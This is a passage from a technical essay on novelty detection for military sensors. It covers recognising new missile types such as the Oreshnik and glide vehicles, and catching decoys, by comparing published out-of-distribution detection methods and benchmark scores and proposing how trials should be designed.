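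*The Story Of Russia’s Secretive RS-26 Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile*, from The War Zone, recounts that many observers identified the Oreshnik as the RS-26 itself, though not conclusively, before the Pentagon spoke. They had in effect named the closest type they knew, and they were partly right. CSIS describes the Oreshnik as probably a modified RS-26, a programme that Russia discontinued in 2018. Analysts widely believe that the RS-26 was itself based on another ICBM, the RS-24 Yars.

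The change from "intercontinental" to "intermediate-range" is smaller than it sounds. The usual boundary is about 5,500 km. CSIS gives the Oreshnik's range as 3,500 to 5,470 km, and *The Pentagon confirmed that the Russian Federation hit Ukraine* (Brovko) gives the RS-26's stated maximum as 6,000 km. Russia has called the RS-26 an ICBM, but many analysts class it as intermediate-range because of the ranges it reached in tests.

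A simple calculation shows how little these classes need to differ in flight. If a missile's motors stop near the ground and it then coasts without air resistance, the lowest speed that will carry it a distance $R$ is

$$v=v_0\sqrt{\frac{2s}{1+s}},\qquad s=\sin\!\left(\frac{R}{2R_E}\right)$$

where $R_E$ is the Earth's radius and $v_0$, about 7.9 km/s, is the speed of a circular orbit at ground level. A range of 5,500 km requires 6.07 km/s, and 6,000 km requires 6.25 km/s. That is a difference of only 3%, which a missile might gain just by carrying a lighter payload.

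People made all these public identifications, with no known use of a classifier. They also had information that a classifier would lack. Brovko reports that the United States received advance warning of the launch through channels meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The case therefore shows that a new missile can be closely related to known ones, but not how often software would confuse them.

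Whether a novelty detector should flag the Oreshnik would also depend on its classifier's labels. If the labels were "short-range", "intermediate-range" and "intercontinental", the Oreshnik would belong to a known class and the detector should accept it. If each label named one missile model, the detector should flag it.

### Unseen variants of aircraft

The closest measured comparison comes from photographs of aircraft. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which also supplied the SSB-hard images for ImageNet. In the aircraft part, the researchers trained a network on 50 variants and tested it on 50 others. They used labelled visual features to group the unseen variants by how closely they resembled the known ones, with 20 rated easy, 17 medium and 13 hard. Their published "hard" scores combine the medium and hard groups.

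Their simplest detector uses the largest logit as a sign of familiarity. Unlike a softmax probability, the logit keeps the overall strength of the evidence. They compared it with ARPL+, which learns a reference point for what each class is *not* and treats distance from that point as evidence that an input belongs to the class.

Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, tried to improve the features themselves by training a network to place the features of different classes at right angles to one another. They also blended pairs of training images so that the network would learn to place ambiguous images away from the centres of the known classes. They aimed to avoid what they call the "familiarity trap", in which a network mistakes a new class for a similar known one, often with high confidence.

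The table gives AUROC in percent. NNGuide is a score that combines the classifier's output with its features.

| Method | Source of result | Easy variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | Vaze and colleagues | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| ARPL+ | Vaze and colleagues | 87.0 | 77.7 |
| Maximum logit | Bahavan and colleagues | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| SpHOR, maximum logit | Bahavan and colleagues | 91.5 | 81.1 |
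| SpHOR, NNGuide | Bahavan and colleagues | 93.1 | 83.1 |

Every method does 8 to 12 points worse on the variants that look more like known ones. If the scores in the first row followed the idealised bell curves used earlier, a threshold that accepts 95% of known aircraft would also accept about 41% of the easy unseen variants and 63% of the hard ones. The hard-variant scores are close to the 84.0% for held-out ground vehicles in radar images, although the two tests have little else in common.

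SpHOR's best score on hard variants is less than a point above the 2021 result, but this comparison understates its improvement. Vaze and colleagues started from a network pretrained on photographs of places, because ImageNet contains classes that overlap with the aircraft. Bahavan and colleagues could not obtain that network and used one pretrained on ImageNet. In their set-up, the older method scored 8.6 points lower on hard variants than Vaze and colleagues had reported, and SpHOR with the same maximum-logit score did 7.4 points better than the older method.

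ImageNet's overlap with the aircraft probably doesn't explain SpHOR's advantage. When Bahavan and colleagues trained without ImageNet, SpHOR still scored 81.5% on hard variants, compared with 72.2% for the older method. But the gap between easy and hard variants was about 8 points without pretraining and about 10 with it.

Resemblance also seems to matter more than the number of new classes. On the ImageNet part of the benchmark, moving from the easy unseen classes to the hard ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. A country may therefore cause a detector more trouble by introducing one missile that closely resembles a known one than by introducing several entirely new designs.

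A photograph of an aircraft can show its engines, tail and windows, while a distant launch may appear only as a bright point and a track, which leaves fewer details for telling variants apart. But the track gains new measurements as the missile flies, so two missiles that look alike at first may become distinguishable later.

### Recognising a rocket from its flight

Dichter (2021), in *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, observed this separation in real launches. He took the altitude and speed of 122 rockets from the public webcasts of three manufacturers and labelled each launch by manufacturer. A nearest-neighbour classifier compared up to 30 seconds of a flight with the other launches. In its best configuration, its error rate for the type of rocket was 12.2%.

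In one example, observations began 140 seconds after lift-off. At first the launch matched two manufacturers' rockets equally well, but after 30 seconds of observation its strongest matches were all rockets from the correct manufacturer. Longer observations generally reduced errors.

To compare flights, Dichter used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to fit another. If $x_n$ and $y_m$ hold the altitude and speed at moments $n$ and $m$ of two flights, the distance is

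$$\text{DTW}(X,Y)=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\lVert x_{n_p}-y_{m_p}\rVert^2$$

where the software chooses the $P$ pairs of moments, in order, that give the lowest total. This lets it match two launches of the same rocket even if their engines burn at different times and rates. It could also hide a new variant. If a more powerful missile passed through the same combinations of altitude and speed 20% sooner, the stretching would remove most of the difference.

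Dichter's classifier must choose one of the three manufacturers, so the experiment does not test novelty detection. But he notes that when a launch follows an unusual path, the classifier has to rely on distant neighbours and is more likely to be wrong. An engineer could use that distance to detect novelty by flagging any launch whose neighbours are beyond a set threshold. This might catch an unusual path, but it would probably accept a new missile that flew like an old one.

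*Semi-Supervised Multiclass Classification with Novelty Detection Using Support Vector Machines* (Dove, 2024) tests novelty detection on simulated missile trajectories. The method first draws a boundary around the known data and uses a threshold to separate outliers from members of an unknown class. It then trains a classifier on the known classes and the inputs flagged as new. Overall accuracy stayed above 90% on three datasets, including in tests with shortened or missing data.

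This is encouraging, but a high overall accuracy can hide missed novelties. If 10% of the test missiles were new, a system that identified every known missile but detected no new ones would still score 90%. Dove's summary gives no separate results for new missiles that resemble known ones and those that don't. The second stage also needs flagged examples of the new class, and the first launch of a new missile supplies only one.

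Good results on known missile types can't replace a test on new ones. Eckert (2020), in *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, added simulated radar noise to simulated flights, and one classifier still identified every missile in the test set. A classifier that accurate on known types can still give a new missile one of the old names.

Radar can also record a range profile, which shows how strongly an object's parts reflect at each distance from the radar. Two missiles on similar paths might have different profiles if their lengths or shapes differ. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a study of target recognition under jamming, cites three methods for rejecting profiles from unknown classes.

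Armed forces are already adopting machine learning for related tasks. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reports that Northrop Grumman was developing software to help the US Space Force find and classify launches and reduce false alarms. According to a Missile Defense Agency notice on BidNet Direct, a procurement site, the agency's Advanced Object Classification software contains 37 algorithms, and the agency wants operators to be able to reconfigure it for emerging threats without returning to the developer. That requirement doesn't show whether the software can recognise a new missile on its first flight.

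A novelty alarm in this setting would need a very low false-alarm rate. C4ISRNET reports that Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents each month. With 2,000 incidents a month, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms, while months or years might pass between new missile types.

### A familiar launch followed by an unfamiliar flight

A hypersonic glide vehicle can look like an ordinary ballistic missile at first because a similar rocket booster launches it. It later pulls up and glides through the upper atmosphere instead of continuing along a ballistic path. Slides from Sandia National Labs, a US weapons laboratory, describe the two kinds of trajectory as "distinctly different". A detector may therefore be right to accept the launch as familiar and then flag the same object several minutes later.

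The pull-up is a large change. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) finds that a glider released from orbit would have to pull up at an altitude of about 50 km. This would slow it by more than 1 km/s, so it would begin its level glide at about 6.5 km/s or less.

How quickly a detector responds depends on how it combines old and new readings. Suppose it receives one reading every 10 seconds, and the scores of familiar readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After 60 familiar readings the vehicle pulls up, and the average score rises to 1.5. If the detector averages the scores of the whole flight, the average after $m$ glide readings, measured in its own standard deviations, is expected to be

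$$\frac{1.5\,m}{\sqrt{60+m}}$$

With an alarm threshold of 2.63 standard deviations, the detector would need about 16 glide readings, or 160 seconds, to trigger an alarm. If a detector scored each block of five readings separately, its expected score would be $1.5\sqrt5\approx3.35$ after the first full block, which takes 50 seconds. At 6 km/s, the vehicle would travel about 660 km in the 110 seconds between the two alarms.

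The threshold is high because each separate block adds another chance of a false alarm. Over the 12 blocks before the pull-up, a threshold of 2.63 standard deviations keeps the chance of at least one false alarm to about 5%. The usual 5% threshold of 1.645 standard deviations would raise it to 46%.

Recognising a new missile by its flight requires sensors that can keep tracking it after launch. According to Law, Gliponeo and colleagues, glide vehicles can evade the existing sensors used to track ballistic missiles because of their paths and manoeuvrability. A warning system could then record the familiar launch but miss the part of the flight that would show the missile is new.

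If the training data included glide vehicles, gliding alone would no longer mark a vehicle as new. *Machine Learning for Speech Forensics and Hypersonic Vehicle Applications* describes using machine learning to distinguish several glide vehicles from one another and from a cone-shaped re-entry vehicle. A new glider would resemble the known gliders throughout its flight, so a detector trained on them would have to identify it by smaller differences.

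Human analysts can also have trouble identifying a new missile that resembles an old one. China reportedly released a glide vehicle during a test in August 2021, but *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* notes that questions remain about whether it was a true glider.

### When a wrong name matters

If a city sounds the same siren for every ballistic missile, mistaking a new type for an old one does not change the warning. The older name may even be useful, because anyone who took the Oreshnik for an RS-26 would have had a roughly correct idea of its origins and range. They could not have learned either from an alarm that only indicated the missile was new.

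The mistake becomes more serious when software uses the label to predict what the missile will do next. Suppose a classifier labels a new missile as an older type whose motors stop at 5.16 km/s, enough for a range of 3,500 km. If the new missile's motors burn 10 seconds longer, accelerating it by 50 metres per second every second, it gains 0.5 km/s. By the same formula as before, its range rises to about 4,500 km. A warning based on the older type would leave out places up to 1,000 km beyond the older type's range.

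This error can shrink once the motors stop. Radar can then measure the missile's speed and direction, and gravity determines most of a ballistic missile's remaining path, however it was classified. But a prediction based on gravity alone fails for a glider once it begins to manoeuvre.

The flight path does not reveal the payload in the same way. Video of the Dnipro attack appeared to show six warheads descending. Suppose defenders assigned two interceptors to each expected warhead. If they mistook a six-warhead missile for an older single-warhead type, they would prepare two interceptors instead of twelve.

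Misidentifying a missile could also make a conventional strike look like a nuclear attack. The defence intelligence company Janes said the missile that hit Dnipro carried a conventional warhead, and thought Russia most likely meant the strike as a strategic signal. Mistaking it for a nuclear-armed ICBM would have been more dangerous if Russia had not warned the United States in advance.

Software can avoid some of these errors by estimating a missile's properties directly instead of looking them up by name. In *Near real-time characterization of unknown missiles in flight using computational intelligence*, Ritz, Dahlen and colleagues (2015) trained a group of neural networks to estimate a missile's diameter from points on its trajectory, such as its position and speed when the motor burns out. They concluded that this was feasible during flight, including for missiles of unknown type. But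 an opponent can disguise a missile's performance by stopping its motor early, a problem they had not yet solved.

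## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Training the network on outside examples that resemble close novelties produces the largest measured improvement in detecting them. This can help with decoys similar to ones engineers have already recorded, but engineers have no recordings of a missile that an adversary has kept secret. Other remedies need less advance knowledge, but their measured effects are smaller.

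### Training on outside examples

One of the radar classifiers described earlier used outlier exposure, which also trains the network on images from outside the known classes. With $C$ known classes and a weight $\alpha$, often 0.5, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}\Bigl[-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p(c\mid x')\Bigr]$$

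The first term is small when a known image $x$ gets a high probability for its correct label $y$. The second is smallest when an outside image $x'$ gets $1/C$ for every class. Suppose the classes are tank, truck and launcher, and the network gives an outside image 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The bracket in the second term is then 2.40, and an even split would lower it to 1.10. Training therefore pushes the network towards an even split for outside images, which a softmax detector can then flag as unfamiliar.

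Zhang and colleagues compared outlier exposure with softmax probability on an ordinary network. The table gives AUROC in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-category subset of ImageNet.

| Known data | Near, softmax | Near, outlier exposure | Far, softmax | Far, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

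On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure removed about 41% of softmax's misrankings on near novelties but only 16% on far ones. If scores follow the idealised bell curves used earlier, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images would accept about half of the near novelties with outlier exposure, down from two-thirds without it.

The choice of outliers probably explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues started with 800 ImageNet categories that do not appear in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets, and removed 203 related to the CIFAR classes. The remaining 597 share no category with the test images, but the researchers consider them similar to Tiny ImageNet and attribute the near-OOD gain to that similarity. The outliers are quite unlike the digits and textures in the far sets, where plain nearest neighbours scored 82.40%, slightly better than outlier exposure, without seeing any outliers.

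The training method matters as well as the choice of outliers. Three other methods used the same 597 categories on CIFAR-100, and none beat softmax by even a point on near novelties. On ImageNet-200, where the outliers were ImageNet's other 800 categories, outlier exposure narrowed the gap from 6.8 points to 4.2, but over 40% of that narrowing came from lower scores on far novelties.

In Inkawhich's radar test, most of the outliers used in training were ships. Outlier exposure improved detection of held-out vehicles most with 10 labelled images of each known type, by 6 points, and by only about 2 points with 1 image or 25. With 20 images per type it scored 81.9%, about the same as the ordinary classifier with 25 (81.7%), so at that stage adding the outliers helped roughly as much as adding five labelled images per type.

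Outlier exposure barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images of known classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.25% to 76.84%. The loss is larger when the images differ from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with and without the same ImageNet outliers, then tested it on known classes in corrupted photographs and in photographs from other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%. They argue that training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs makes it less able to recognise familiar things when they look different.

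Inkawhich's classifier lost much less accuracy. On four known vehicle types seen from a steeper angle, it fell from 82.0% to 81.0%. The network was frozen, so the outliers could not change its features, which may explain the difference.

Engineers can also give the network an "unknown" class and train it on outside examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknowns. The network put new objects such as bottles and cans in the unknown class, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Similarly, an unknown class filled with inflatable tanks might catch another inflatable tank, but could miss a new armoured vehicle that is closer to the real tanks.

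Li and colleagues nonetheless call adding a class for novel inputs the most natural way to correct the mismatch between classification and novelty detection, provided its examples represent the novelties that will arrive. They consider that condition unrealistic in many settings.

### Synthetic look-alikes

When engineers have no suitable outsiders, they can make artificial ones from the known data. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, blend the features of two images from different known classes:

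$$h_{\text{mix}}=\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j$$

They choose $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1. Before blending, they train the network until each class forms a tight cluster and the clusters lie evenly spread at about the same distance $m$ from a common centre. A blend of two cluster centres is then closer to the common centre than either of them:

$$\text{distance}^2=m^2\left[1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\frac{C}{C-1}\right]$$

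With 100 classes, an equal blend lies at about 70% of the usual distance from the centre. Engineers add a component to the network that trains it to keep such blends close to the centre, so that novel images should end up there too. They then remove the component and apply an ordinary novelty score.

BootOOD reaches a near-OOD AUROC of 92.40% on CIFAR-10, 83.09% on CIFAR-100 and 84.16% on ImageNet-200. These are 4.4, 2.8 and 0.8 points better than softmax in the table above, with little or no loss of accuracy on known classes. Wang and colleagues claim to beat outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, but Zhang and colleagues measured 88.30% for outlier exposure under the same protocol. BootOOD's main results cover only near novelties, so they don't show how much BootOOD narrows the gap.

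The results also depend on choosing the right score for each dataset. A score based on the length of the feature vector gave the 92.40% on CIFAR-10 but only 43.09% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. With softmax probability as the score, BootOOD got 89.17% on CIFAR-10, below the 90.70% that Wang and colleagues list for nearest neighbours on an ordinary network. They say they chose each score using only known images, but that doesn't directly test how well a score separates novel ones.

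Blending relies on close novelties lying between known classes. A tank with features of two known types might well lie there, but a good copy of one launcher should lie inside that launcher's cluster, where blending provides no training examples.

Simpler changes to training can do about as well as BootOOD. RegMixup also trains on blends of known images, but gives them blended labels instead of treating them as novel. With softmax probability as the novelty score, it scored 84.13% on near novelties for ImageNet-200, practically the same as BootOOD.

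AugMix trains a network on altered copies of each known image. On the full ImageNet benchmark, it raised the ASH detector's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16% and its far-OOD AUROC from 95.74% to 96.05%. It also raised the share of known images the network labelled correctly from 76.18% to 77.63%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied copies teach the network to rely less on incidental patterns. When the test included known classes under changed conditions, AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, another novelty score, from 61.21% to 69.66%.

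AugMix therefore avoids the main drawback of outlier exposure, but it does not make ASH reliable. ASH with AugMix would still accept about 63% of near novelties, compared with 71% without AugMix, by the bell-curve estimate. On ImageNet-200, the combination gained only half a point.

### Reporting a broader class

A system that can't identify the exact type could report "tracked vehicle, type unknown". Engineers first arrange the known types in a tree, for example with the T-62 and T-72 under "tank" and tanks under "tracked vehicle". The probability of a group $g$ is the sum for the types in it:

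$$P(g\mid x)=\sum_{c\in g}p(c\mid x)$$

The system then reports the most specific label that passes a threshold, say 90%. Suppose an image gets 50% for T-72, 35% for T-62, 9% for the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and 6% for a truck. The two tanks add up to only 85%, but including the BMP-2 brings "tracked vehicle" to 94%, so the system reports "tracked vehicle, type unknown".

A blurred picture of an ordinary T-72 could produce the same answer, so that answer means the software could not decide on a type, not that the vehicle is new. If the software gives a new tank a 97% score for T-72, it still reports a T-72. To catch that mistake, engineers would need a separate novelty score for each level of the tree. An image far from every known tank type, but within the normal variation of tracked vehicles, could then get the broader label.

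The right level also depends on what the operator wants to know. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of individual breeds treats a typical dog as 100 times more unusual than a typical cat. Modelling only "dog" and "cat" removes this distortion, but then a new breed of dog no longer counts as novel.

MOS, the method with two levels of labels in the ImageNet tests, adds an "others" option to each group of classes and flags an image when every group assigns it there. It lost the least AUROC when Zhang and colleagues added images of known classes under changed conditions, so grouping may make a detector less sensitive to such changes. But it was less accurate on ordinary known images, at 72.81% against 76.18% for the standard network. These results don't measure how often a system would give a new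 object the correct broader label.

For a new missile, the label "ballistic missile, type unknown" would be correct, and operators would know not to rely on an older type's range. For an inflatable tank, the broader label "tracked vehicle" would be as wrong as the specific one, because the decoy is not a vehicle.

### Adding a sensor

A decoy that resembles the real object on camera may not resemble it on radar. Suppose a decoy passes the camera's detector 90% of the time and the radar's 30% of the time, and the system raises an alarm if either detector flags it. The decoy then passes both 27% of the time if the errors are independent, 30% if it always passes the camera when it passes the radar, and 20% if the two passes coincide as rarely as possible. Radar alone would miss the decoy 30% of the time, so adding the camera reduces misses by at most 10 percentage points.

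The second sensor also adds false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of real launchers, and these errors are independent, the pair flags almost 10%. To get back to 5%, engineers would have to relax both thresholds until each detector flags about 2.5%. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the decoy would then pass the radar 42% of the time and the camera 94%. It would pass both 39% of the time, which is worse than using radar alone at a 5% false-alarm rate.

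Two sensors of similar quality work much better together. If the decoy passed each one 30% of the time, it would pass both about 17% of the time after the same adjustment. A weighted combination of the scores could also make a weak camera slightly useful, but choosing the weights requires knowing which sensor is better against decoys. The decoy's maker can respond by adding reflectors. If these raise the decoy's pass rate on radar from 30% to 80%, it passes both original detectors 72% of the time when their errors are independent, and up to 80% when they coincide.

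In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well an action classifier could recognise its own mistakes using different inputs. The table gives their results for softmax probability on HAC, a collection of short everyday videos. The last column is the share of wrong labels accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct ones.

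| Inputs | Actions labelled correctly (%) | AUROC (%) | Wrong labels accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and sound | 68.35 | 82.46 | 71.01 |
| Video and sound | 88.07 | 86.30 | 57.69 |
| Video and motion | 82.11 | 89.27 | 66.67 |
| All three | 87.16 | 91.35 | 42.86 |

Combining video, sound and motion gave the best error detection, although the classifier was slightly less accurate than with video and sound alone. The sample is small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 218 clips, with only 28 mistakes when the system used all three inputs. The "motion" input is an estimate of movement computed from the video, so it is not an independent sensor as radar would be.

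Liu and colleagues found that a system is sometimes less confident using several inputs than using one of them alone. Across four datasets, this happened more often on wrong predictions than on correct ones, by 22.0% to 52.4%, which makes it a useful warning sign. They suggest that the inputs conflict in such cases.

To train a model on conflicting features, engineers create artificial examples by swapping some of one input's features with another's. They split each example's label between the correct action and an extra "outlier" class, giving the outlier class more weight as they swap more features. They can control how difficult the examples are, from close to the known data to plainly wrong, by changing how many features they swap.

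They combined this with a penalty for losing confidence when inputs are combined, and tested the result on novel videos using the energy score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known videos, the share of novel videos accepted fell from 44.9% to 31.6% on UCF101, the hardest of four test sets. On EPIC-Kitchens, an easy set of cooking videos, it barely changed, from 8.1% to 8.3%. A remedy for near novelties should show this pattern, but the videos contain no deliberate imitations. A decoy that fooled the camera but not the radar might produce the kind of conflict used in training, while one that fooled both would not, much as coordinated false signals can defeat a comparison between receivers.

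### A fair trial

An armed force would have to test each of these remedies on several separate groups of objects to find out whether it works on decoys, because a single average across the groups could hide a failure in any one of them.

| Objects in the trial | Result to report |
|---|---|
| Known objects in ordinary conditions | False alarms and correct labels |
| Known objects in fog, under netting or at new angles | The same, for each condition |
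| Types and variants missing from training | Share accepted, with each type left out in turn |
| Decoys made by an independent team | Share accepted, for each design |
| Unrelated objects and sensor faults | Share accepted |

The decoy makers should work separately from the detector's developers, who may otherwise build decoys with the flaws their software already looks for. The objects used for training, adjusting settings and final testing should come from different designs and, where possible, different manufacturers. Zhang and colleagues keep novel categories separate this way for photographs. Engineers should fix the threshold before they see the final test objects, since an operator can't adjust it for a decoy that hasn't yet appeared.

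A trial with decoys should also include known objects under changed conditions, because a detector can catch more decoys by flagging more of everything. If one detector catches 80% of decoys but flags 50% of real launchers in fog, and another catches 60% but flags only 10%, the right choice depends on the weather and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Results should show how the share of decoys accepted rises as the decoys become more realistic. Testers need a measure of realism that does not come from the detector's scores, or the results will be partly circular. Li and colleagues used a language model to compare the meanings of class names, but that is a poor guide to how closely a plywood launcher matches a real one. Testers could instead change one property at a time, such as size, heat or radar reflection, and record how far each reading lies from the average for real launchers.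 They could also ask trained analysts to sort the images without telling them which objects are fake.

A small trial can make a detector look better than it is. If a detector catches all 30 decoys in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it misses less than 1% would take about 300 decoys with no misses. Three hundred pictures of one decoy would show only how the detector handles that design.

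A second round should give the decoy team access to the detector, or a close copy, to look for weak points. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that deliberately altered inputs can easily defeat existing detectors. Comparing the results of the two rounds would show how much the system's protection depends on secrecy.

### When the detector stays silent

If the detector raises no alarm, the object's score fell on the familiar side of the threshold. To judge from this how likely the object is to be a decoy, the operator also needs to estimate how common decoys are and how often they go undetected.

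When a detector accepts an object, that is much weaker evidence against a look-alike, such as a decoy, than against random noise. Suppose 10% of apparent launchers are decoys, and the detector accepts 95% of real launchers and 59% of decoys (the rough estimate derived earlier for held-out vehicles on radar). An object it accepts still has about a 6.5% chance of being a decoy. If the 10% were random noise instead, of which the detector accepts about 2%, an accepted object would have about a 0.2% chance of being noise.

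The absence of an alarm does not confirm the label either. In the video tests by Liu and colleagues, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct labels also accepted between 43% and 71% of wrong ones, depending on the inputs. The detector also raises no alarm for objects that the search software never marked.

If decoys are very good, the lack of a flag can be evidence that an object is a decoy rather than a real launcher. Suppose the detector flags 5% of real launchers but none of the decoys, because they all look like an average launcher. If an object had a 10% chance of being a decoy beforehand, that chance rises to about 10.5% when it goes unflagged.
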